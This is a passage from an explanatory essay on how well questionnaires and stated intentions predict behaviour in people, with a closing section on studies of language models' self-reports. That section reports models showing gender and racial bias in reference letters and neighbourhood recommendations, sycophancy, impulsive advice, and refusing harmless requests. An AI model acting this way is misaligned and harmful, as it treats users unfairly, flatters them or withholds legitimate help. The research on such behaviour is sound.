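| Social norm and intention | 137 | 0.34 |
| Perceived control and intention | 144 | 0.43 |
| Intention and behaviour | 48 | 0.47 |
| Perceived control and behaviour | 60 | 0.37 |

Intention correlated with behaviour at 0.47, well above Mischel's range. Adding people's perceived control raised the correlation only to 0.52. The social norm was the weakest predictor of intention, partly because many researchers measured it with a single question. Where they used several, its correlation with intention was 0.38 rather than 0.28.

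Other meta-analyses of intention and behaviour give similar averages, mostly between 0.45 and 0.62. *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices* reports 0.45 across 60 tests. Individual studies vary widely around these averages, possibly because people differ in how much control they have over the behaviour. In 9 of the 19 studies that tested this, intentions predicted behaviour better among people who felt more in control. A later meta-analysis of health behaviours, *Moderation Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior*, supports this result but leaves much of the variation between studies unexplained.

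An intention also predicts behaviour better if it stays the same until the time to act. In a study by Sheeran and colleagues, students stated twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intention correlated with reported studying at 0.58 among students whose intentions had stayed about the same, but at 0.08 among those whose intentions had shifted. Long delays also weaken the prediction. In research on condom use, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 after one month and 0.12 after a year.

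People who do not intend to do something desirable rarely do it, so most mismatches between intention and behaviour come from people who intend to act but don't. Sheeran found that between 26% and 57% of people who intended to use condoms, have a cancer screening or exercise did not follow through. Many people who fail to act on an intention report that they forgot, and asking people in advance when, where and how they will act makes them more likely to do it.

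### Reported behaviour and recorded behaviour

Much of this evidence shares a weakness with experience sampling, which is that the behaviour is also self-reported. In one exercise study, people gave their attitude to exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next fortnight. Two weeks later they reported whether they had done so. The correlation was 0.53, but the two questions were almost identical, and someone who wants to look fit or consistent can raise the correlation without exercising.

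Armitage and Conner therefore separated the tests by how researchers had measured behaviour. Intention and perceived control together predicted self-reported behaviour at 0.55 in 44 tests, and behaviour that researchers had observed or taken from records at 0.44 in 19 tests. If perceived control adds as little for recorded behaviour as it does overall, intention alone would correlate with recorded behaviour at a little over 0.40. This estimate is a fairer comparison with the 0.20 for extraversion and recorded talking, and it is still about twice as high.

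Some of the drop from 0.55 to 0.44 may come from poor matching rather than from self-reports inflating the correlation. Recorded behaviour often matches the question less closely than a self-report does, and the compatibility principle predicts that this lowers the correlation. In a study of diet, Armitage and Conner asked people whether they had eaten a low-fat diet and also estimated what percentage of their calories came from fat. The intention questions had been about eating a low-fat diet, so they matched the self-report almost word for word but did not match the percentage. Somebody can sincerely believe that she eats a low-fat diet without knowing her percentage.

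In other cases the self-report seems to be the problem. Hessing, Elffers and Weigel compared people's reports of their own tax evasion with official documents. Attitudes and social norms correlated with self-reported evasion but not with documented evasion, even though the researchers took considerable trouble to protect anonymity. If they had used only the self-reports, they would have concluded that attitudes predict tax evasion.

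### Does changing an intention change behaviour?

A correlation of 0.47 does not show that intentions cause behaviour. Someone who goes running every Tuesday will say she intends to run next Tuesday, and her habit may cause both the answer and the run. Past behaviour does predict future behaviour even after controlling for everything in the theory.

Experiments can deal with this problem by changing one group's intentions but not another's. Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis combined 47 experiments that succeeded in doing this. On average, the groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intention but only 0.36 in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group, and did more of the behaviour than about 64% of it.

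This result, which psychologists often cite as evidence of a gap between intention and behaviour, shows a gap about as large as the correlation already implies. If the whole correlation of 0.47 arose because intention causes behaviour, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations should raise behaviour by 0.47 × 0.66, or 0.31 standard deviations. The experiments found a slightly larger increase, which fits the view that intentions affect behaviour. They cannot prove it, because a programme that persuades people to exercise may also teach them how or give them company. When McDermott (2016) took up the question, no study had identified which techniques change intentions, which made it hard to design an experiment that changes only intentions.

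A question about a specific behaviour can still predict it badly. In the early 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, who received courteous service almost everywhere. He then wrote to the same hotels and restaurants to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and nearly all of those that answered said no. LaPiere had asked about an intention, although textbooks present the study as one about attitudes. He also wrote to establishments rather than individuals, so the person who wrote the refusal may never have met the couple. Even if the same person had served them, it is easier to refuse "members of the Chinese race" by post than to turn away two polite people at the desk.

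### Reports of the act itself

A question matches the measured behaviour most closely when it asks about the same act the researcher recorded, over the same period. People then don't have to predict their behaviour or follow through on a plan. Yet in Vazire and Mehl's recorder study, students' ratings of their own everyday acts correlated with the recordings at only 0.26 on average.

Forgetting lowers the correlation only if some people forget more than others, so poor memory alone does not explain this. Other errors also vary from person to person. When asked how much they drink, some people leave out the glass of wine they have while cooking, and some answer for last week, when they were ill, instead of a typical week. A motive to hide behaviour can distort the answers more than carelessness does, because the people with the most to hide may also leave out the most. This could be why attitudes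 were unrelated to the tax records but related to the confessions.

The recordings are also an imperfect measure of people's habits. In the earlier example, a five-day average of talking had a reliability of 0.56. Even if people knew their long-run averages perfectly, their reports would correlate with the recording at only 0.75, the square root of 0.56. A report about those five days in particular could correlate more strongly, but the students had rated their habits in general.

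### Breadth against precision

Specific questions predict the behaviour they ask about much better than broad ones do, but broad questions can predict a wider range of behaviour, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a researcher records 20 sociable acts, such as speaking at a meeting or phoning a friend, and that any two of them correlate at 0.14, as the boys' behaviours did in Newcomb's summer camp. A question about speaking at the meeting correlates at 0.50 with doing so, and is related to the other acts only through their correlation with speaking. An extraversion questionnaire correlates at 0.20 with every act.

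| | Speaking at the meeting | Each of the other 19 acts | Total of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the meeting | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Extraversion questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

A question about one meeting predicts behaviour at that meeting far better than the trait questionnaire does, but it is far worse at predicting the total across many acts. Twenty such questions, one for each act, would predict every act better than the questionnaire and take no longer to answer than many trait scales. However, the researcher would have to know in advance which 20 acts mattered, and ask again once those occasions had passed.

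In attitude studies too, broad questions predict broad behaviour better than they predict single acts. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about their attitudes to religion and about 100 religious behaviours. The attitudes were usually poor predictors of any one behaviour but correlated with the total at 0.61 to 0.71. Participants reported all 100 behaviours themselves, so these figures are probably too high, but studies of real behaviour show the same pattern. *Increasing Attitude-Behavior Correspondence by Broadening the Scope of the Behavioral Measure* measured the environmental attitudes of 44 residents of a town, then offered them chances to act on those attitudes over eight months. Attitudes correlated with single acts at 0.29 on average and more strongly with an index that combined them. In a study by Sivacek and Crano, students' attitudes to a proposed compulsory exam correlated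 at 0.34 to 0.43 with signing a petition against it, volunteering to help and the number of hours they pledged. The correlation with all three combined was 0.60.

In the last section, averaging helped by cancelling out chance variation. Ajzen and colleagues argue that combining different acts is also the only way to cover everything a term like "discrimination" means. A researcher could measure perfectly whether a landlord rents a flat to someone with a mental illness and still have a poor measure of discrimination, because the landlord might discriminate in other ways.

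The same trade-off limits how well a personality questionnaire can predict any one act. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 study in which Elleman and colleagues compared people's Big Five traits with their own reports of 200 everyday activities. The ten strongest correlations averaged 0.36 for extraversion and 0.18 for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. Picking the strongest ten out of 200 favours correlations inflated by chance, so a new sample would probably give lower figures.

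But the activities ranged widely, and some were related to more than one trait. Planning a party, for example, was related to both extraversion and agreeableness. Someone designing specific questions would also probably not think of every relevant behaviour. An earlier study of 400 activities found that people who scored high on intellect, a trait close to openness, spent more time lounging around the house without clothes on.

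## What keeps the correlation low when both sides are measured well?

Even when a researcher uses a reliable questionnaire, matches its questions to the behaviour and records that behaviour for weeks, the correlation is usually well below 1. This is partly because a trait is only one of many causes of what people do. People also do not always know, or admit, what they are like.

### One trait among many causes

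In 1989 the psychologists Stephan Ahadi and Ed Diener questioned an assumption behind the complaints about low correlations, which was that each behaviour should have a single trait behind it. How much someone talks on a given day may depend on extraversion, but also on mood, health, work and who else is around. Suppose that n causes are independent of each other, count equally and together determine the behaviour completely. Each of them then correlates with the behaviour at:

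r = 1/√n

With 4 causes the correlation is 0.50, with 11 it is 0.30, and with 25 it is 0.20. The formula comes from adding variances. If each of n causes has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. Each cause's covariance with the sum is just its own variance of 1, so the correlation is 1/√n.

Ahadi and Diener simulated two behaviours, each completely determined by three traits, one of which they shared. The correlations were low to moderate, even though luck, situations and measurement error played no part. Strube (1991), in *Multiple Determinants and Effect Size*, replied that the simulation was unnecessary because the algebra of adding variables gives the exact answer. If the three traits count equally, each correlates with the behaviour at 0.58, and the two behaviours correlate with each other at 0.33. A situationist who saw only the 0.33 might wrongly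 conclude that the situation matters more than the person.

The algebra also covers causes that are unequal or correlated. If one of eleven independent causes is three times as strong as each of the others, it correlates with the behaviour at 0.69, while each of the others correlates with it at 0.23. So a behaviour can have many causes and still be fairly predictable from one of them. Strube adds, in an encyclopaedia entry also called *Multiple Determinants and Effect Size* (2015), that two variables correlate more strongly when they share many causes, especially if those causes are themselves correlated. The table shows how much the results change if equal causes correlate with each other at only 0.20.

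| Number of equal causes | Correlation of each with the behaviour, if independent | If the causes correlate at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 11 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The higher figures for each cause include some of the effects of the others. If extraverts have more friends, and more friends make people talk more, extraversion will correlate with talking partly because of the friends. Related causes can also have opposite effects. Extraverts may spend more evenings at concerts, where it is too loud to talk. If extraversion and concert-going are the only two causes of talking, have equally strong but opposite effects, and correlate at 0.50, then extraversion correlates with talking at 0.50, compared with 0.71 if the two causes were independent.

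Funder cites Ahadi and Diener for the view that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 are about the highest possible when behaviour has several causes. That is too strong, because it holds only when there are roughly six to eleven unrelated causes of similar strength. Nobody has counted the causes of talking, so one can always pick a number that fits the correlation. The argument does show that traits can matter a great deal even when the correlation is low.

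The many causes of behaviour also help to explain why averaging over days raises the correlation. If talking has 25 equal and independent causes, including extraversion, and 20 of them, such as mood or a sore throat, change from day to day, then extraversion correlates with one day's talking at 0.20. Over a very large number of days, the 20 changing causes cancel out. Extraversion is then one of five remaining causes, and the correlation reaches its maximum of 0.45.

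People's behaviour at a given moment may depend more on passing causes than on lasting ones. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites earlier research in which differences between people accounted for only 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary behaviour. With those shares, even a perfect measure of people's lasting level could correlate with their behaviour at a single moment at no more than 0.42 to 0.57, the square roots of the shares. These figures are based on people's reports of their own behaviour.

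### Situations that leave little choice

Causes may not simply add up in this way, because the effect of one may depend on the others. Many psychologists believe that personality matters less in a strong situation, where rules, incentives or other people make it obvious what to do. For example, conscientious and careless drivers both stop at a red light. A free afternoon is a weak situation, because people have to decide for themselves how to spend it.

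If a situation makes everyone do the same thing, there is nothing left to predict. But most situations only reduce the differences between people, and a correlation does not depend on how large those differences are. In the invented group whose daily talking has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, a correlation of 0.30 means that extraversion contributes a standard deviation of 18 minutes and everything else contributes 57. Suppose these people start work in a quiet office. If its rules halve only the effect of extraversion, the correlation falls to 0.16. If they halve the other effects too, people differ half as much, but the correlation is still 0.30. A strong situation lowers the correlation only if it reduces the trait's effect by a larger proportion than it reduces the other causes and the measurement error.

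The evidence for this idea is weaker than its popularity suggests. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced the claim's origins and found a gap between it and the research meant to support it. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) are more favourable and write that many studies support the general idea. But they add that psychologists often treat it as a truism, which may have discouraged them from studying the strength of situations properly.

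Research on jobs partly supports this idea. Wilmot (2021) compared how well personality predicts performance in different occupations, and found that it generally did so best in moderately complex jobs and less well in both simpler and more complex ones. If freedom to choose were all that mattered, we might expect the highest correlations in the most complex jobs, where employers can least easily prescribe what to do. However, complexity is not quite the same as freedom, so this is an imperfect test of the idea.

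Wilmot also found that a trait predicts performance better where the job calls for it, such as agreeableness in healthcare and extraversion in sales and management. Experts rated which traits each kind of job required, and in 77% of the occupational groups, the two traits they rated highest were also the two that predicted performance best. A situation can therefore bring out a trait as well as suppress it. Leikas's morning messages may be an example. They told people to do something kind, yet the link between trait agreeableness and agreeable behaviour seemed to get stronger.

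Funder cites William Chaplin's 1991 observation that robust, replicable interactions between person and situation are hard to find. This is partly because researchers cannot easily say what situation somebody is in. Two commuters may sit in the same traffic jam, one feeling trapped and the other enjoying some music.

*Construal and Contact* tried to separate the situations people meet from how they interpret them. In one study, 189 people took part in six weekly online group discussions, which followed a fixed procedure so that everyone met much the same situation. In another, 1,596 people reported during daily life who they were with, where they were and what they were doing. In both studies, how people saw the situation had small to medium links with their behaviour and feelings. Since these links appeared even when everyone met similar situations, interpretation seems to matter a good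 deal. In daily life, some links changed direction depending on the company, place or activity.

The participants rated both the situation and their own behaviour, often in the same few minutes, so someone in a bad mood could have rated both more negatively. But if the result holds, the variance due to the person overlaps with the variance due to the situation. Someone high in neuroticism, for example, may face stressful situations more often and also see more threat in ordinary ones.

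### What other people know better

A questionnaire about extraversion measures how extraverted people think they are, and they may be wrong. Researchers estimate how wrong by checking whether self-ratings or observer ratings agree better with behaviour.

Simine Vazire proposed that whether people or those around them are the better judges of their personality depends on the trait. People should be better at judging their own neuroticism and other traits that are hard for others to see, because they know their own worries. Others should be better at judging traits on which it is embarrassing to score low, such as intelligence, because they have less at stake. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), 165 people rated themselves, were rated by four friends and up to four strangers, and then took a series of behavioural tests. The results fitted the proposal. People were the best judges of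 their own neuroticism and friends were the best judges of intellect, while all three kinds of rater judged extraversion about equally well.

Vanity is a poor explanation for the result on intellect. In an account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that close friends and relatives often rated people's intelligence and looks more favourably than the people rated themselves. The friends' and relatives' ratings were still realistic, because the highest ones went to the people who were in fact the most intelligent or attractive. The self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality, since some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she describes motives that distort self-perception in many directions, not only upwards, and such scattered errors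 lower a correlation.

People can misjudge themselves without any motive to do so. In *Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves*, Vazire and Carlson attribute some blind spots to a lack of information. For example, a man who frowns when he concentrates may not know that his colleagues find him unfriendly.

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) is the largest comparison, with three meta-analyses covering 263 samples and more than 44,000 people. Observers' ratings agreed more with self-ratings when the observers were closer to the person. For conscientiousness, the average correlation was 0.42 for family members, 0.38 for friends, 0.18 for colleagues and 0.13 for strangers. Working with someone for years apparently gives little more insight into how they see themselves than meeting them once.

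Connelly and Ones then compared how well the two kinds of rating predict three outcomes. The correlations in the table are for ratings by a single observer. They are higher than the raw figures because Connelly and Ones corrected them for unreliability in the outcome. The two self-report figures for grades come from two earlier meta-analyses.

| Outcome | Trait | One observer | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
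| First impression on strangers | Extraversion | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| First impression on strangers | Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Grades | Conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.25 and 0.18 |
| Grades | Emotional stability | 0.27 | 0.22 and 0.00 |
| Job performance | Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Job performance | Openness | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Job performance | Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Job performance | Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.11 |

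Observers' ratings predicted grades and job performance clearly better than self-reports did, but they predicted first impressions no better. Adding a self-report to one observer's rating of conscientiousness raised the correlation with job performance only from 0.29 to 0.31. *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits* (Oh, Wang and Mount, 2011), a separate meta-analysis of job performance, also found an advantage for observers, though the two meta-analyses probably share many studies.

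The observers' results rest on only four to nine samples for each trait and outcome, whereas some of the self-report figures come from more than a hundred. Some observers may also have known the outcome. Observers' ratings of extraversion correlated with grades at 0.35, although self-reported extraversion is almost unrelated to grades. The high correlations came mostly from school principals, referees and interviewers, while ratings by friends and classmates correlated much less strongly. A principal who knows that a pupil is successful may well describe that pupil as lively and outgoing.

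Colleagues also see the person at work, which gives them another advantage in predicting job performance. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* tested whether this explains their success, using 291 raters of 97 people. Ratings from acquaintances who knew the person only outside work still predicted performance better than self-ratings did, so the observers seem to have been more accurate in general.

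Job performance is usually rated by another person, and two outsiders may agree for reasons that have little to do with behaviour. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by coding what people do. According to W. W. Norton's *Accurate Self-Knowledge*, acquaintances in the 1996 study by Kolar and colleagues predicted behaviour better than the participants did in nearly every comparison, including talkativeness and assertiveness. Self-ratings do better with feelings. Connelly and Ones cite two studies in which self-ratings predicted people's daily records of their emotions better than observers' ratings did.

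### Predicting one's own good deeds

People also misjudge what they will do. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked people how likely they and their peers were to do something generous or selfless, then compared the predictions with what people did. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives figures for three such situations, including a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate.

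| Act | Said they would do it | Predicted for others | Did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |

People were far too optimistic about themselves but fairly realistic about others. Epley and Dunning's last two studies suggest that this is because people consider how common a behaviour is when predicting what others will do, but are unwilling to do so when predicting what they will do themselves.

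People also think that circumstances affect them less than they affect others. In an experiment by Emily Balcetis and Dunning, a research assistant spilled a box of jigsaw pieces in front of students who were either alone or in a group of three. Students who only read about the experiment said they would be about 90% likely to help in either case, but expected helping among other students to fall from 72% when alone to 50% in a group. In the real experiment it fell from 50% to 23%, a drop similar to the one they had predicted for others.

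These errors concern absolute accuracy, so they don't necessarily lower a correlation. In one of Dunning's voting studies, the correlation between people's predictions and whether they voted was 0.51, which is high for this field. Strangers who had read five pieces of information about each person's view of the election predicted almost as well, with a correlation of 0.48.

Optimism lowers the correlation when the question allows only yes or no. If 83% of students say they will buy a daffodil and 43% do, at least 40% of the sample are wrong. Even if every buyer had said yes, the correlation between answer and purchase would be only 0.39. A scale from "certainly not" to "certainly" would avoid some of this loss, because it can separate students who are sure from those who are hopeful.

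The size of the error also differs between groups. Balcetis, Dunning and a colleague asked children at a summer school on Mallorca how many sweets they would give to other children, and a week later asked them to give some. Children from individualist countries such as Britain gave far fewer than they had predicted, while those from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave about as many as they had predicted. In a sample that mixed the two groups, a child's prediction would be a poorer guide to what the child gave than it was within either group.

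### Flattering answers and different yardsticks

Socially desirable responding is the habit of choosing answers that make one look good. It includes deliberate deception, as when a job applicant falsely claims to love deadlines, and self-deception, in which people sincerely believe a flattering answer. Either kind lowers the correlation with behaviour only if some people do it more than others, or if so many people choose the top answer that the scale can no longer separate them.

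Researchers have tried to measure this habit with questionnaires, typically by asking about small faults that almost everyone has, such as gossiping or losing one's temper, and treating people who deny them as fakers. Connelly and Ones describe these scales' record of detecting distortion as disappointing. A post on the blog Replication Index argues that the best known of them, the Marlowe-Crowne scale, really measures agreeableness and conscientiousness. Someone who says she never gossips may be lying, but she may also be unusually kind. If she is, a researcher who corrects her personality scores for lying would remove some of the trait under study.

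Honest and well-informed people can still answer on different scales, because a statement such as "I am talkative" does not specify a comparison group. In a hypothetical example, students in a quiet hall of residence talk for 135 minutes a day on average and students in a lively one for 225, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes within each hall. If every student accurately rates their talkativeness relative to their own hall, answers and behaviour correlate perfectly within each hall. Across both halls together the correlation is only 0.66, because a student who talks for 180 minutes counts as talkative in the quiet hall and quiet in the lively one.

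People also interpret the same question differently. In a 1998 study that Connelly and Ones describe, Robert McCrae and colleagues gave couples a questionnaire about one of the partners, then interviewed them about the items they disagreed on. The most common explanations were that the partners had understood the item differently or had been thinking of different occasions. The couples almost never mentioned faking, though people who had faked might not have admitted it to an interviewer.

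### Does dishonesty explain the gap?

Lying does not seem to be the main reason people's answers predict behaviour badly. If it were, observers with no reason to lie should predict behaviour much better, but they do only somewhat better, and only for some outcomes. A person who flatters herself on a questionnaire does so whatever the researcher later compares it with, so her self-rating should also be worse than a friend's rating at predicting the impression she makes on strangers. Connelly and Ones found no such difference, and therefore doubt that biased answering is the only explanation for the observers' advantage. Vazire and Mehl found that people close to the participants were about as accurate as the participants themselves at predicting everyday acts captured by a sound recorder.

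Even where observers' ratings predict best, they leave most of the variance unexplained. Their ratings of conscientiousness correlate with grades at 0.41, which leaves 83% unexplained. A single observer is an imperfect judge, but Connelly and Ones estimate that even the average conscientiousness rating from a very large number of observers would correlate with job performance at 0.55, leaving about 70% of the variance unexplained. They extrapolated that estimate from seven samples with 1,190 people in total.

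The data also limit how much lying is plausible. Suppose a questionnaire would correlate with some behaviour at 0.60 if everyone were honest, and differences in self-flattery, unrelated to the trait, reduce this to 0.30. Flattery would then have to make up three quarters of the variance in the answers, and the questionnaire could not correlate above 0.50 with even a perfect outside measure of the trait. In Connelly and Ones's data, self-ratings correlated with spouses' ratings at an average of 0.50 for extraversion and 0.46 for conscientiousness. Spouses are not perfect judges, so correlations this close to the maximum make flattery on that scale hard to believe, unless people deceive their spouses in the same way as they deceive researchers.

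If dishonesty is the main problem, anonymous answers should also predict behaviour much better than named ones. The evidence here is less direct, because a researcher has to match each questionnaire to a record of the same person's behaviour and can usually offer only a code number and a promise of confidentiality. Participants in the recorder studies had nothing obvious to gain by exaggerating how much they talk, yet extraversion correlated with recorded talking at only 0.20. A better test would ask only half the participants for their names and compare how well each group's answers predict its recordings.

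Dishonesty can matter a great deal when people have strong reasons to hide their behaviour, and the study of tax evasion suggests that a promise of anonymity may not prevent it. People aren't penalised for talking or watching television, so the tax study doesn't explain low correlations for ordinary behaviour like this, and the recorder studies don't show that people answer honestly about their taxes.

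### Dividing the gap between its causes

There is no single way to divide the gap into a percentage from imperfect self-knowledge and a percentage from everything else, because the effects of the causes multiply rather than add. Suppose that extraversion correlates at 0.60 with how much people talk in the long run, that this long-run average correlates at 0.45 with talking on one day, and that the questionnaire correlates at 0.80 with extraversion. If the errors are unrelated, the questionnaire correlates with one day's talking at 0.60 × 0.45 × 0.80, or about 0.22.

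| What the researcher improves | Resulting correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.22 |
| Perfect self-reports | 0.27 |
| Long-run average instead of one day | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Perfect self-knowledge and honesty would raise the correlation by 0.05 if the researcher records one day and by 0.12 if she has the long-run average. Because the gain depends on how much behaviour she records, neither number is the true contribution of self-knowledge. The remaining gap between 0.60 and 1 comes from lasting causes of talking other than extraversion, so better measurement can't close it.

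In Fleeson and Gallagher's meta-analysis, averaging reports more than doubled the correlation for extraversion, so passing influences must account for much of the weakness of single reports. Replacing self-ratings with one observer's ratings changed the correlations by between zero and about 0.2 for conscientiousness, depending on the outcome. These gains come from different people and different behaviours, so they can be roughly compared but not added up.

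There isn't even a rough figure for how much strong situations, in which most people act alike, lower the correlation. Researchers also can't tell from the correlation alone whether people misreport themselves out of ignorance or dishonesty, because a man who wrongly believes he is generous and a man who pretends to be generous circle the same number on the questionnaire.

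## Do language models' self-reports predict what they do?

Researchers also give personality questionnaires to language models, the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives, called the prompt. To get a self-report, a researcher writes a prompt containing a statement such as "I am talkative" and a rating scale, and asks for a number. Collecting these answers takes much less work than testing behaviour, so they would be useful to developers if they predicted how a model will act.

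A model's reply depends on the text of the current conversation, and a new conversation normally starts without any text from earlier ones. The reply also depends partly on chance, because the program draws each word from a range of likely ones. Researchers therefore give a model the same statement many times and average the answers.

Researchers can compare self-reports with behaviour across models or within one. A between-case correlation shows, for example, whether the models that report the most caution also act most cautiously. A within-model correlation compares repeated runs of a single model, usually with small changes to its instructions or to the randomness of its replies.

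### How steady are the answers?

A model's answers can be very steady if the prompt stays the same. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) put 300 items to each model 30 times, always in a fresh conversation. Scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or more.

Changing the prompt can greatly change a model's answers, though. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. When the researchers reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as people did. When they reversed the order of the answer options, which hardly affects people, many models gave different answers. On the sexism questionnaire, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, kept the same answer only 19% of the time.

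Contreras found a similar problem with the type of question. Some of the 300 items were direct statements and others were short scenarios with four options, written to cover the same tendencies. The models' rankings on the statements were unrelated to their rankings on the scenarios, with an average correlation of -0.07. A high correlation between runs therefore shows only that a model answers a particular prompt consistently, not that it has a stable trait.

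### Broad traits and laboratory tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. The models completed a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, then did tasks adapted from research on people:

- In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones.
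- To measure social bias, the researchers had the model pair names from two social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- For honesty, the model answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review.
- For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, the model answered a moral dilemma and then met the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

Han and colleagues ran each test 27 times per model, varying the instructions and the amount of randomness. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5% if the runs were independent, so the results were probably not all due to chance. But only 52% of the significant links were in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

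Larger models did somewhat better. For Qwen3 235B, 82% of all links ran in the same direction as in humans, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's result differed significantly from 50%, and one significant result among 12 models could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also told models to take on a personality. Instructions to be agreeable greatly increased self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy. Instructions to be self-controlled raised self-regulation scores but did not significantly change risk-taking in the card game. A developer who checked only the questionnaires would have concluded that the instructions worked.

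Further training had a similar effect on the answers. Han and colleagues compared six small instruction-tuned models with their versions from before that training. The trained versions' answers on the Big Five varied 40% less, and their traits were related to each other more as they are in people. So training can produce a more coherent personality profile without making it a better guide to behaviour.

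The study used broad traits to predict behaviour on narrow tasks, which works poorly for people too. Its results may therefore reflect the questionnaires more than the models. Several later studies matched the questions to the behaviour more closely.

### Prejudice in questionnaires and in practice

Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a task that people might give a chatbot. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in whether they said they were Black or white, and the researchers checked whether white users were offered better-off areas. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and GPT-4o scored the advice.

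The researchers ranked 16 models by questionnaire score and again by behaviour, leaving out one model that did not follow the task instructions well enough. The correlations between the rankings were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more prejudice in their behaviour. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and community.

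Models that scored higher on the racism questionnaire also tended to score higher on the sexism questionnaire (a correlation of 0.47), as people do. A researcher who looked only at the questionnaires could have taken this as evidence that they worked.

Jung and colleagues suggest that statements such as "Women are too easily offended" may set off a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the questionnaire measures how well a model recognises a sensitive question. This would also fit the racism results, where the larger models in a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but show more bias in their recommendations.

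With 16 models, a true correlation of zero could easily show up as anything from about -0.5 to 0.5, so the negative correlations don't justify predicting that a model will do the opposite of what it reports. The researchers also used only one task for each kind of prejudice. A model might write stereotyped letters and still treat male and female job applicants equally in other ways.

### Advice in matching situations

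In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) built their behavioural test directly from the questionnaire items. They rewrote statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that other people do so.

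They then used a language model to write 16 dilemmas for each of 155 statements, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred. This left 2,262 dilemmas. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

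The researchers asked 25 models for advice on each dilemma 20 times and compared the advice with how strongly the models said they agreed with the rewritten statements. They used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model that generally favours empathy might reasonably advise against it when the other person is plainly in the wrong.

All 25 models scored in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This mismatch is hard to interpret because the share of impulsive advice depends partly on how tempting the researchers made the impulsive option. Comparing models with each other is a better test, and models with higher scores often did not give more impulsive advice than the others. A model's ratings also did not predict which statements it would follow. On several traits, some models were less likely to give advice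 that fitted the statements they agreed with most.

Random variation in the advice is unlikely to explain these results, because a model usually chose the same action in more than 90% of its replies, even on dilemmas that split people evenly. However, different models also tended to choose the same action. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83%, however divided people were. This left little variation between models for their ratings to predict.

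Models often list the arguments for both sides, but the researchers prevented this in the test by telling them to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences. A model that usually hedges may have no strong tendency either way until someone makes it choose.

### Questions written for language models

Questionnaires written for people might fail because they ask about traits that don't matter in a chatbot. Contreras therefore wrote items about what language models do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and agreeing too readily with users. The 25 models' answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

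Contreras measured behaviour by sending the models 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and collecting 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models rated all of them. No model rated replies from its own developer's models.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and machine ratings | Human and machine ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
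| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | -0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

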